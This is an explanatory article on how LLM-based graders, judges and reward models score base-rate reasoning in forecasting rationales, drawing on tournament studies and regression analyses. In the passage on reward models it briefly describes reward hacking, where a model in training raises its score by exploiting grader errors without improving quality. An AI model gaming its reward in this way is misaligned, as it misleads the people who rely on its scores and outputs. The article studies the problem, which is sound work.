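# How automated graders of reasoning quality treat reference-class arguments

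## Reference-class arguments and the systems that grade them

A reference-class argument estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. For example, to estimate whether a new restaurant will survive its first three years, someone can look up what share of new restaurants in the same city did. The past cases form the reference class, sometimes called the "comparison class", and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. Psychologists have recommended such arguments since the 1970s, and organisers of forecasting tournaments teach them to new participants.

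A reference-class argument usually appears in a rationale, the written explanation that accompanies a forecast. People used to do nearly all the grading, but large language models (LLMs) can now do it cheaply and in bulk. Their grades can also be used to train a model to write the kind of answer that scores well. A grader that gives base rates too little credit could therefore train a model to leave them out, even where they would have improved its forecasts. Graders are suspected of favoring narrative analysis, which explains an outcome through actors, motives and a chain of causes.

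### Two rationales about one missile

One question in a 2019 forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium range or longer between 20 June and 30 September. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues quote two of the answers in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un, when he feels ignored, "goes to great lengths to get the attention of everyone in the room". Another wrote that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017.

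The sentence about Kim takes the inside view, which bases a forecast only on the particulars of the present case. The sentence about 2017 takes the outside view, which starts from similar past cases. It gives a date but no rate, so it is not yet a complete reference-class argument, though a reader could use it to work out a rate.

Many rationales are more mixed than these. A third entry on the same question describes a recurring cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, notes that President Trump had other crises to deal with, mentions the tests of 2017, and concludes that a launch was possible but not very likely. It combines history with motive and doesn't derive its conclusion from a count of past cases. It therefore makes sense to reserve the term "reference-class argument" for reasoning that derives its probability wholly or mainly from a base rate.

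The outcome does little to show which forecaster reasoned better. On 10 September, inside the window, North Korea fired two rockets that flew 330 km, according to *North Korea Launches Two Missiles* (2019), part of a launch tracker kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That is well short of medium range, which usually begins at about 1,000 km. On 2 October, two days after the window closed, North Korea launched a missile with a reported reach of 1,900 km, according to CSIS's *DPRK Tests New Sub-launched Missile*. So the question probably resolved "no", which seems to vindicate the forecaster who looked up the date. If the window had closed two days later, the result would have favored the forecaster who tried to work out what Kim was thinking.

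Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues grant that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class that groups dissimilar cases, but they expect reference classes to do better over many questions.

The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their 1977 paper, *Intuitive Prediction*, separated "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about outcomes in similar cases. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, the novel's author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called the two approaches "internal" and "external". The current names came later, and "inside view" appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman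 and Dan Lovallo.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how the idea came to him. He was leading a team writing a school textbook, and its members privately guessed that the work would take one and a half to two and a half more years. One of them, a curriculum expert, then thought back over similar teams. About 40 percent had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in under seven years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke and refuses to count it as evidence. He defends the outside view on general grounds, as a baseline that the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case.

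### From a count to a probability

Suppose a certain kind of event has happened in 2 of the last 40 quarters, and the question is whether it will happen in the next one. The base rate is 2/40, or 5 percent, and a forecaster with no other information can use that as the forecast.

Some forecasters add a correction that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. With s events in n periods, Laplace's rule gives

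(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here is 3/42, or about 7.1 percent. The rule follows from treating the true rate as unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible beforehand, and averaging over the values in proportion to how well they fit the record. In practice it amounts to adding two imaginary quarters, one with the event and one without.

Laplace's correction hardly matters with 40 quarters of data, but it can change the answer substantially with only a few. If North Korea's last launch of the relevant type was in 2017, five full quarters had passed without one when the tournament question opened. The raw base rate over those quarters is zero, and a forecast of zero treats a launch as impossible. Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14 percent. Starting the count in 2017 gives a different figure, so the forecast also depends on a judgment about which reference class to use.

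A question may also cover more time than the period used to count events. At 5 percent a quarter, the chance of at least one event in two quarters is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, if the quarters are independent. Missile tests tend to come in bursts, so that assumption is doubtful for them.

To find out whether such numbers are any good, tournaments commonly use the Brier score. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, define it for yes-or-no questions as

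Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The table shows what four forecasts would earn, with a last column for their average score if the true chance of the event is 5 percent.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens | Average score at a true chance of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
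| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 7.1% | 0.0051 | 0.8622 | 0.0480 |
| 30% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.1100 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Forecasters get the best average score over time by stating the true chance, whatever it is, rather than shading it up or down for effect. But when the true chance is 5 percent, the event still happens one time in twenty, and then a forecaster who said 30 percent scores much better than one who said 5 percent, without having reasoned any better.

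Because of that noise, researchers measure accuracy at two levels. At the forecast level, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues subtract the forecaster's Brier score from that of the crowd (the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people), so that forecasters aren't penalised for answering hard questions. At the forecaster level, they average a person's standardised scores over all the questions they answered in a season. Averaging cancels out much of the luck, and this alone makes correlations between reasoning and accuracy far larger at the forecaster level.

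### What goes in and what comes out

"Automated grader" covers three rather different devices, and findings about one do not carry over to the others without argument.

A pattern scorer takes a text and a list of named kinds of reasoning, and scores the text on each kind. The most developed example for forecasts uses the sixty Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) built by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a forecast with its rationale and a plain-language description of all sixty patterns. For each pattern, the model returned 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. One pattern, Statistical Reasoning, covers forming a comparison class and deriving a base rate, but also basic statistics and model-building. Scoring some 55,000 rationales cost about $400. An older scorer, from Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, gives a single number between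 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a rationale contains a comparison class.

These scores can't be used to judge a rationale's quality until someone decides how much each should count. For example, a 2 for Statistical Reasoning and a 2 for Extreme Confidence don't by themselves make a rationale good or bad. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues set the weights by fitting a regression of accuracy on the pattern scores, then used its coefficients to combine the scores into one composite grade. A pattern scorer can still score a text incorrectly, but anyone can inspect the weights.

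An LLM judge takes a question, one or two answers and some instructions, and returns a rating or a choice of the better answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge that chooses between answers as a function from a question and two responses to 0 or 1. The instructions may mention base rates, accuracy, or only "quality". The weight the judge gives to a base rate isn't visible, so an outsider can only infer it from many grades.

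A reward model takes in a prompt and a single response and puts out one number. Its developers train it on preferences, typically records of which of two responses people liked better, and then train another model to produce responses that raise the number. The number has no unit, so a score of −5.6 means nothing alone. Differences do carry meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons which Bharadwaj and colleagues set out, the probability that response A is preferred to response B is

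P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point gap between two reward model scores corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a two-point gap to an 88 percent chance. An error in a reward model does more damage than the same error in a judge whose ratings aren't used for training, because the model in training will learn to produce whatever the error favours. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without an improvement in quality.

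A grader's type depends on how the model is set up, not on which model it is. GPT-4o was the pattern scorer for the EQMs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it as an LLM judge.

### When a grader under-rewards

A grader under-rewards a feature of reasoning when it gives the feature less weight than the feature's link to accuracy warrants. Showing this takes evidence of both the weight and the link. A grader that scores stories highly may be right to do so, if good stories go with good forecasts. And a strong link between base rates and accuracy doesn't show that a grader under-rewards base rates, because it may already give them full credit.

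Grading by accuracy is also a choice. An editor who grades rationales by how much they teach a reader about North Korea could correctly mark down one that only counts past launches. The criticism that graders under-reward reference-class arguments applies to graders whose scores are meant to measure how good a forecast is or to train a forecasting model.

One test compares weights. Take a large set of rationales with known outcomes and measure several features of each, such as the use of a base rate, the length and the degree of confidence. Rescale the features to a common spread, which statisticians call standardising. Then fit two regressions on the same features, one to predict the grade and one to predict accuracy. Finally, divide each coefficient by the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients in its own regression. This last step matters because outcomes are noisy and grades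 much less so, which leaves the accuracy coefficients small across the board. Invented figures show the effect:

| Feature | Coefficient for accuracy | Relative weight | Coefficient for grade | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate argument | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Length | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.13 | −0.65 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

This grader gives base rates only a third of the relative weight they should have, because length accounts for most of the grade. The raw coefficients alone, 0.10 against 0.06, would suggest that it overweights base rates.

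Karvetski, Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on human raters, using 5,190 rationales, with fifty of the EQMs and the square root of the word count as predictors. Length received the largest weight in the model of the ratings but a small negative weight in the model of accuracy, so the raters over-rewarded it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a simpler comparison, using human preference instead of accuracy. Across five features of style, including length and jargon, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

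The weights are relative, so adding a feature to the regressions changes all of them. They also describe association, not cause. People who cite base rates may be more diligent in ways that no feature on the list captures, and the weight on citing base rates would then include the effect of that diligence. This hardly matters for a grader used only to pick out good forecasts, since a sign of diligence helps with that. But the weights don't show that teaching a model to cite base rates would make it more accurate.

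The other test works on the text itself. It is needed because comparing the grades of two rationales may not show whether the judge prefers one style of reasoning. Suppose an LLM judge gives a base-rate rationale 5 points out of 10 and a narrative rationale 8.5. The base-rate rationale has 50 words, cites no sources and forecasts 5 percent. The narrative one has 150 words, cites four sources and forecasts 30 percent. Suppose also that the judge starts at 4 points and adds one point for every 50 words, a quarter of a point per source, and half a point if the forecast lies between 10 and 90 percent. This rule produces both grades exactly without considering the style of reasoning, so the whole 3.5-point gap comes from length, sources and the stated probability.

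The comparison can even get the direction of a bias wrong. If the rule also added a full point for any base-rate argument, the grades would be 6 for the base-rate rationale and 8.5 for the other, so a judge that favours base rates would still appear to be against them. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because base-rate rationales may well be shorter as a group, and for rare events their probabilities will be closer to zero.

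A matched rewrite test removes the confusion by changing one feature of a text, holding the rest fixed and comparing the grades. If both rationales are 100 words long, cite two sources and forecast 5 percent, the first version of the rule gives each of them 6.5. The second version gives the base-rate text 7.5 and the narrative 6.5, so the bonus is really one point. The narrative could argue for 5 percent on the grounds that Kim is in talks with Washington and has more to gain from waiting.

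In practice an LLM has to do the rewriting, and LLMs also correct things they weren't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a correction for this and tests it on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typing errors to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o, told to change only the opening, also fixed the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing those two texts suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This third text also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across all the reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimates from single rewrites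 and from raw averages drifted away from it.

The correction works only if rewriting introduces the same unwanted changes in both directions. Spelling changes meet that condition, but changes to forecasts may not. Rewriting a narrative forecast into base-rate form must add a count of past cases, while rewriting in the other direction removes the count and adds motives. A judge that rewards any figure would then appear to value base rates. A careful experiment would use the same number of figures in both versions and check that the count is real.

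A matched pair shows whether the grade changes with the style of argument, and in which direction. Even a perfect pair cannot show how much higher the base-rate version should be graded, because both texts give the same probability and so get the same Brier score. The size of the link between base rates and accuracy has to come from the regression on outcomes. If base rates have a positive weight there, and grades stay flat or fall when a base-rate argument replaces a narrative one, the grader gives base rates too little credit. Nobody appears to have published that experiment for forecasts, so the case for or against the graders has to draw on separate studies of what predicts accuracy and of what raises a grade.

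## How software detects base-rate reasoning in text

To study whether graders give base rates enough credit, researchers first have to find the base rates, and forecasting tournaments produce far too many rationales to read by hand. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, produced more than 400,000. In its last year, forecasters could tick a box to report that they had considered a comparison class. Because people's reports of their own reasoning are unreliable, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues built a classifier that works from the text instead. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the final version of their paper as *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022).

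### Telltale words

The researchers started with 100 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament. For each question, they picked one rationale that contained a comparison class and one that didn't, so that the software couldn't tell the two groups apart by topic. If all the base-rate examples had been about commodity prices and all the others about Brexit, the software might have learned to treat "gold" and "crude" as signs of base-rate reasoning.

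They then turned the 200 rationales into a table of word counts, with a row for each rationale and a column for each common word, and fitted a random forest to it. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts texts by a series of simple tests, such as whether the word "average" appears, and the classifier's score combines the results of all the trees. The most useful words included "year", "month", "last" and "past", along with "data", "average" and "highest", and comparative words such as "below" and "than".

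The researchers trained the forest on between 5 and 60 of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating each test 100 times with a new random draw. The AUC, which is the chance that a rationale with a comparison class would score higher than one without, rose as the training sample grew. The researchers fitted the final version to all 200 rationales and tested it on more than 300 new ones from the same tournament. One of the researchers had graded these blind, from 0 for no comparison class to 3 for one clearly used. The classifier's scores correlated with the grades at r = .52.

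The paper calls that correlation a large effect. It is useful for averages over many rationales but rather weak for a single text, since the classifier accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in the human grades (the square of the correlation). With only one grader, it is also impossible to tell how much of the remaining variation is the classifier's error and how much is the grader's.

A table of word counts discards word order and most of the meaning, so some errors are easy to predict. Software that relies on it can flag "The last year was worse than anyone expected, and the data are alarming", which contains four of the telltale words but no comparison class, and miss "Coups in this region nearly always fail", which makes a claim about a base rate without using any of them. A decision tree can test for combinations of words, which helps a little, but it can't identify what the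 writer was averaging.

Length is another problem, since a longer text has more chances to include the right words. In the 2019 data, forecasters' average classifier scores correlated with their average word counts at more than .70. In the ACE data, an extra 100 words was associated with an increase of about 0.1 in the score. Training in probability, which included lessons on reference classes, was associated with an increase of only 0.02 after the researchers controlled for length. Setting out a comparison class takes words, so part of the link with length is legitimate. But a difference in score between a 30-word rationale and a 200-word one may be mostly due to length.

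The classifier didn't agree much with the tick-box self-reports either. The two measures correlated at .29 across 1,048 forecasters. This is only weak evidence against the classifier, because the self-reports are so doubtful.

The same research used two other automated text measures, and neither detects base rates. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that scores a text from 0 to 100 on how heavily it uses words from preset categories. "Did" and "ago" count towards past focus, and "maybe" and "perhaps" towards tentativeness. Someone who reasons from past cases will tend to score high on past focus, but so will someone who recounts what Kim Jong Un did last spring.

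Integrative complexity is a seven-point measure of how far a text recognises different viewpoints and connects them. One-dimensional, right-or-wrong reasoning gets a 1, and explicit treatment of trade-offs between perspectives gets a 7. An automated tool estimates the score from words and phrases. It also separately scores dialectical complexity, which involves competing views ("however"), and elaborative complexity, which involves reasons that reinforce each other ("moreover"). The North Korea rationale about a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid scored 4. Another, which cited launches that May and predicted more because the regime "has no fear", scored 1.5. Even a complete reference-class argument, such as "2 of the last 40 quarters, so 5 percent", would presumably score near the bottom.

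### Sixty definitions in one prompt

An LLM can detect a kind of reasoning from a description of it instead of a list of words. In Karvetski, Huang and colleagues' pipeline for their Explanation Quality Markers, GPT-4o receives the names and definitions of all sixty patterns, followed by the forecasting question, the possible answers, the resolution rules, and the forecast's date, probability and rationale. The researchers supply no worked examples and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. GPT-4o returns sixty scores and a one-sentence summary of the forecaster's reasoning.

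Their sample prompt is about whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster put the chance at 2 percent because time was running out and the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, which Kim had shown no willingness to do. By the definitions, this rationale should score on Timing, which covers forecasts that consider the time left, and probably on Causal Reasoning. It shouldn't score on Statistical Reasoning, because it doesn't mention how often stalled talks have resumed.

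Four of the definitions matter most for reference-class arguments. Before scoring the full sample, the researchers predicted how each pattern would relate to accuracy.

| Pattern | What counts as evidence of it | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | Logical or statistical use of "past occurrences or data", for example "forming a comparison class and deriving a baserate" | Positive |
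| Inside View | Analysis of "only the dynamics of the current question", without past events or precedent | Negative |
| Causal Reasoning | "At least one current or future key driver", clearly integrated into the forecast and not merely speculative | Neutral |
| Best Practices | Past trends or averages, the last occurrence of the event, or precedents weighed against differences in the present case | Positive |

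None of these patterns identifies only reference-class arguments. Statistical Reasoning also covers a forecaster who extends a trend in the gold price. One forecaster received credit under Best Practices for noting that North Korea's last relevant launch was in 2017, though the rationale never gave a rate. A rationale can score 2 on both Causal Reasoning and Statistical Reasoning, so the two aren't opposites. Another pattern, Statistical Causal Blend, covers that mixture.

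In the ACE sample, GPT-4o found at least some Causal Reasoning in 77 percent of rationales and at least some Statistical Reasoning in 19 percent. Full reference-class arguments are probably rarer, because the 19 percent includes partial scores and other kinds of statistics.

To turn the scores into a single grade, the researchers first dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1 percent of rationales. They then used LASSO, a form of regression that chooses the weights on the remaining fifty patterns to minimise

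sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The second term is a penalty that reduces a pattern's weight to exactly zero if the pattern adds little. A larger λ removes more patterns. In the model for single forecasts, 19 of the fifty patterns kept nonzero weights.

The composite grade is a prediction, in Brier points, of how much better or worse the forecast will do than the crowd. A rationale with average scores on every pattern gets −0.045. Forecast and Rationale Align, which measures whether the stated probability fits the reasoning, has the largest positive weight, 0.023. A rationale one standard deviation above average on that pattern and average on the rest gets −0.022. A rationale one standard deviation above average on Extreme Confidence, which has a weight of −0.019, and average on the rest gets −0.064. The researchers divided the 368 questions into five groups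 and graded the rationales in each group with weights fitted to the other four, so no rationale affected the weights used to grade it.

Statistical Reasoning has a weight of only 0.001 in this model, and Best Practices and Statistical Causal Blend have none. Adding a base rate to a rationale therefore hardly changes the grade, unless it also changes the scores on other patterns, such as Simplification Bias. LASSO weights reflect what each pattern adds after accounting for the others, so they don't show whether base rates predict accuracy on their own.

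The researchers also built a composite from the older tools, including the random forest, LIWC and integrative complexity. It correlated with the new composite at only .16 on single rationales, but at .69 on forecasters' averages over a season. With either the old or new tools, a forecaster's average score is more dependable than the score for a single text.

### Agreement between models and prompts

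If base-rate reasoning is really there in the text, a different model should find it too. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score all 55,463 rationales again and compared the results using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters with uncommon patterns. Two scorers who each flagged a random 19 percent of rationales for Statistical Reasoning would agree 69 percent of the time (0.19² + 0.81²), but their kappa would be zero. Across all sixty patterns, GPT-4o and Gemini reached a kappa of .59, conventionally considered moderate agreement. Statistical Reasoning was among the most consistent patterns, with a kappa above .60 and a correlation above .70, while some other patterns had kappas below .20. Base rates may be easier to agree on because they tend to come with visible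 signs in the text, such as counts and dates.

Scores can correlate highly even when graders differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by LLMs, points out that human raters who track a criterion equally well can differ systematically in how harshly they mark. Kappa partly reflects such differences, since it penalises two scorers who rank texts alike but give different scores. A figure such as the 19 percent for Statistical Reasoning still depends on the threshold applied by a particular model, in this case a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

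The researchers also tried six variations on the prompt. They shuffled the definitions, had the model write scores as words, dropped the one-sentence summary, removed the pattern names from the reply, removed both the names and the summary, and cut the scale to two points. GPT-4o gave the same score as with the original prompt in 82.0 to 95.3 percent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did so in 86.0 to 92.8 percent.

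Those percentages are less impressive than they look. The average rationale showed 10.7 of the sixty patterns, so about 82 percent of the original scores were zeros, and a program that returned only zeros would have matched them about as often as GPT-4o did in its worst variation. That variation left the pattern names out of the reply, and 6.6 percent of scores moved by the full two points. Shuffling the definitions moved only 1 percent that far. Without the names, GPT-4o may have put some scores in the wrong positions in the list of sixty numbers.

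The biggest failure came when the models scored each pattern in a separate request. The researchers tested this on 500 random rationales, with sixty requests per rationale. Only 59.6 percent of GPT-4o's scores matched the originals, well below the all-zeros program's rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 75.0 percent.

GPT-4o gave 497 of the 500 rationales the top score for Forecast and Rationale Misalign, meaning that the probability clearly didn't fit the reasoning. It gave 473 the top score for Forecaster Error, which covers slips such as calling an event unlikely and then giving it a high probability. When GPT-4o had scored the patterns together, Forecaster Error was so rare that the researchers dropped it, along with nine others.

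The researchers suggest that related definitions help the model tell patterns apart. For example, a misaligned forecast is easier to recognise alongside the definition of an aligned one. Another possible explanation is that asking about a single fault works like a leading question, and the experiment can't separate the two. The researchers didn't single out Statistical Reasoning as one of the three anomalous patterns, but the reliability figures for the full set of sixty may not apply when a model is prompted only to report whether a rationale uses a base rate.

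Scoring all the criteria together carries its own risk, the halo effect, in which a general impression of a text affects the scores for its separate qualities. A fluent, well-sourced rationale might get credit for statistical reasoning that it doesn't contain. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to judge criteria separately. The size of the halo effect in LLMs is unsettled. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the planned comparison suggested that LLMs show at least as much of it as trained human raters, but a further check with matched scoring instruments found no credible excess.

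### Real and invented base rates

Human coders could help settle which scoring method is more accurate by marking each pattern in a sample of rationales. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues report no such coding. Consistency between models or prompts is a poor substitute, because two models can make the same mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small LLM judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

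The best evidence that the patterns measure what they are named for comes from an experiment within ACE. The organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, including the use of reference classes. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who didn't. The trained group scored higher on Statistical Reasoning, Statistical Causal Blend and Best Practices, and on two patterns related to facts and news sources. They also wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0, but all five differences were significant with or without an adjustment for length.

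So the scores rise when people learn to reason with base rates, or at least to write as though they do. The training also taught forecasters a vocabulary, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the vocabulary alone.

A more basic limit is that the pipeline never checks a base rate against the historical record. Suppose a forecaster writes that 3 of the last 20 governments of a certain kind fell within a year, and so gives the present one a 15 percent chance of doing the same. That is clear evidence of Statistical Reasoning and should earn a 2, even if the true count was 9 of 20 or the forecaster made the numbers up. GPT-4o might have learned the real figure in training, but the definition concerns only whether the reasoning is present. Even the Fact Based pattern requires only "verifiable details", which need not have been verified.

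Some of the other patterns catch faults visible in the text. Clustering Illusion covers strong conclusions drawn from a few data points, and Forecast and Rationale Misalign should flag a forecaster who cites a 5 percent base rate and then forecasts 40 percent without explanation. A badly chosen reference class is harder to catch. Two forecasters who start their count of North Korean launches in different years would both deserve full marks for Statistical Reasoning, even if their base rates were far apart.

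## How well base-rate reasoning predicts accuracy

Much of the evidence for using base rates in forecasting comes from a training course that took less than an hour. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the ACE tournament, gave the course to randomly chosen forecasters and built it around a ten-part checklist, CHAMPS KNOW.

| Letter | Advice to the forecaster |
|---|---|
| C | Find comparison classes and calculate base rates |
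| H | Hunt for information and share it |
| A | Adjust the forecast as evidence changes |
| M | Use mathematical or statistical models |
| P | Hold post-mortems on past successes and failures |
| S | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | Know the powerful people involved and how they will use their influence |
| N | Know the norms and rules of the institutions involved |
| O | Look for other perspectives, to catch blind spots |
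| W | Allow for wildcards, rare events that would upset expectations |

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over a control group across four years. For forecasters who would otherwise average 0.20, that would lower the score by 0.012 to 0.022.

The result supports the checklist as a whole, and comparison classes are only one of its ten items. The items on powerful people and institutions require the kind of case knowledge used in narrative analysis. Chang and colleagues call for research into which parts of the training improved accuracy. They also found that forecasters who more often reported using comparison classes did better, but Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues consider this far from decisive because forecasters reported their reasoning by ticking boxes. In the tournament's last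 year, those self-reports correlated with accuracy at only .15, while scores from the Karvetski team's text classifier correlated at .33 for the same 1,048 forecasters.

That year the organisers also ran an experiment on rewarding good form. They told some trained forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed CHAMPS KNOW, not on their accuracy. Those working alone averaged 62 words per rationale, against 46 for other trained forecasters working alone, but their average standardised accuracy was 0.00 against 0.01 (higher is better). In teams, the figures were 73 words against 54, and 0.18 against 0.21. Forecasters judged on both form and accuracy did slightly better, at 0.09 alone and 0.22 in teams.

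In a regression over all four years, grading by the checklist was associated with a gain in accuracy of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork. After adjustment for length, grading by the checklist also raised the classifier's comparison-class score about as much as training did. So people wrote more base-rate language when it counted towards their grade, but their accuracy improved little.

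### Comparison classes in two tournaments

To test the link between comparison classes and accuracy, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over each person's rationales. Their data from the 2019 tournament included 27,507 forecasts from 485 people whom IARPA had recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured accuracy against a same-day consensus forecast. The average comparison-class score correlated with accuracy at .18, compared with .12 for average word count and .20 for dialectical complexity, a measure of competing views in a text.

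In the ACE data, with 1,948 combinations of forecaster and year, the correlation between comparison-class scores and accuracy was .32, the highest of any text measure tried. Based on the squared correlations, the scores account for about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy in 2019 and 10 percent in ACE.

The ACE correlation pools groups that differed in more than their use of base rates. Superforecasters, the top performers from earlier years, worked together in elite teams and averaged between 0.38 and 0.45 on standardised accuracy, while untrained people working alone averaged between −0.07 and −0.17. Training, teamwork and superforecaster status were also associated with higher comparison-class scores, so some of the correlation may come from good colleagues or from selection for past success. The 2019 forecasters had no training groups or teams, and the correlation among them was little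 more than half as large. The questions and people also differed, so pooling may not fully explain the gap between the two correlations.

### Accuracy in 55,463 rationales

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues ran the largest test, using their Explanation Quality Markers. From 424,764 ACE rationales, they kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, provided it had at least ten words. The length rule mattered because ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", accounted for roughly 175,000 entries. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions. For the forecaster-level analysis, they used 1,770 combinations of forecaster and season with at least ten usable rationales each.

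The main predictions were preregistered. The composite grade correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters, compared with .06 and .39 for the composite of older text tools. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer instead of GPT-4o, the new composite's correlations were .15 and .54.

A correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. To see whether a higher correlation was achievable, the researchers fitted the composite on one season, applied it to the next, and compared it with other ways to identify good forecasts. The table gives the average correlations with accuracy over three pairs of seasons.

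| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| EQM composite | .16 | .55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | .13 | .57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Composite of older text tools | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

One rationale predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the writer's track record did, but a track record was clearly better at predicting a forecaster's accuracy. The .55 in the forecaster column isn't directly comparable with the .51 above, partly because that column uses a version of accuracy that pulls the scores of people who answered few questions towards the average.

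These results cover fifty patterns together, most of them unrelated to base rates. The random-forest classifier is a more direct measure. It had a correlation of .28 at the forecaster level, the highest of the older features, though seven of the EQM patterns did better. The square root of word count reached .24, so the classifier did only slightly better than length.

For single forecasts, none of the older features had a correlation with accuracy above .03. Whether the classifier detects a comparison class in a rationale is therefore almost useless for predicting that forecast's accuracy.

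Averaging accounts for some of the rise at forecaster level, but the two accuracy measures also differ. The forecast-level measure uses only a person's initial forecast, whereas the forecaster-level measure covers the whole life of each question and so rewards people who return and update. People who look up base rates may also be more likely to check the news later. Length shows the same contrast, with a correlation below .01 for single forecasts and .24 for forecasters, and both features probably identify diligent people in part.

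### Why Statistical Reasoning gets almost no weight

GPT-4o found Causal Reasoning about four times as often as Statistical Reasoning. A selection of regression weights from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues shows that Statistical Reasoning doesn't stand out as a predictor of accuracy, although it should if base rates are both rare and valuable. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so weights can only be compared within a column.

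| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Timing | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Causal Reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Inside View | 0 | −0.027 |
| Simplification Bias | −0.005 | −0.036 |

At the forecaster level, reasoning that ignores the outside view, measured by the Inside View score, clearly predicts lower accuracy. A higher Statistical Reasoning score, however, doesn't seem to predict higher accuracy. This is probably because the two scores overlap. Nearly any base-rate argument mentions precedent, which keeps its Inside View score low, so the Statistical Reasoning score may add little information.

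With just two standardised predictors, the weight on the first in an ordinary regression is

weight₁ = (r₁ − ρ × r₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' separate correlations with accuracy and ρ is their correlation with each other. Suppose Statistical Reasoning correlates with accuracy at .25, Inside View at −.30, and the two with each other at −.80. The weight on Statistical Reasoning is then (0.25 − 0.24) / 0.36, or about 0.03, and the weight on Inside View is (−0.30 + 0.20) / 0.36, or about −0.28. Taken separately, the two predict accuracy almost equally well, but one gets roughly ten times the weight of the other. A modest LASSO penalty would cut the smaller weight to exactly zero.

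Those figures are invented, but overlap also distorts the real weights, as Causal Reasoning shows. In an ordinary regression without the LASSO penalty, its coefficient at forecaster level was −0.065, the largest in absolute value of all fifty patterns. Yet when the researchers looked at each pattern alone, none in the analytical family, which includes Causal and Statistical Reasoning, correlated negatively with accuracy. Causal Reasoning's coefficient is negative only when the regression holds constant related patterns such as Concrete Reasoning, which has a positive coefficient, so the negative sign does not show that people who explain causes forecast badly.

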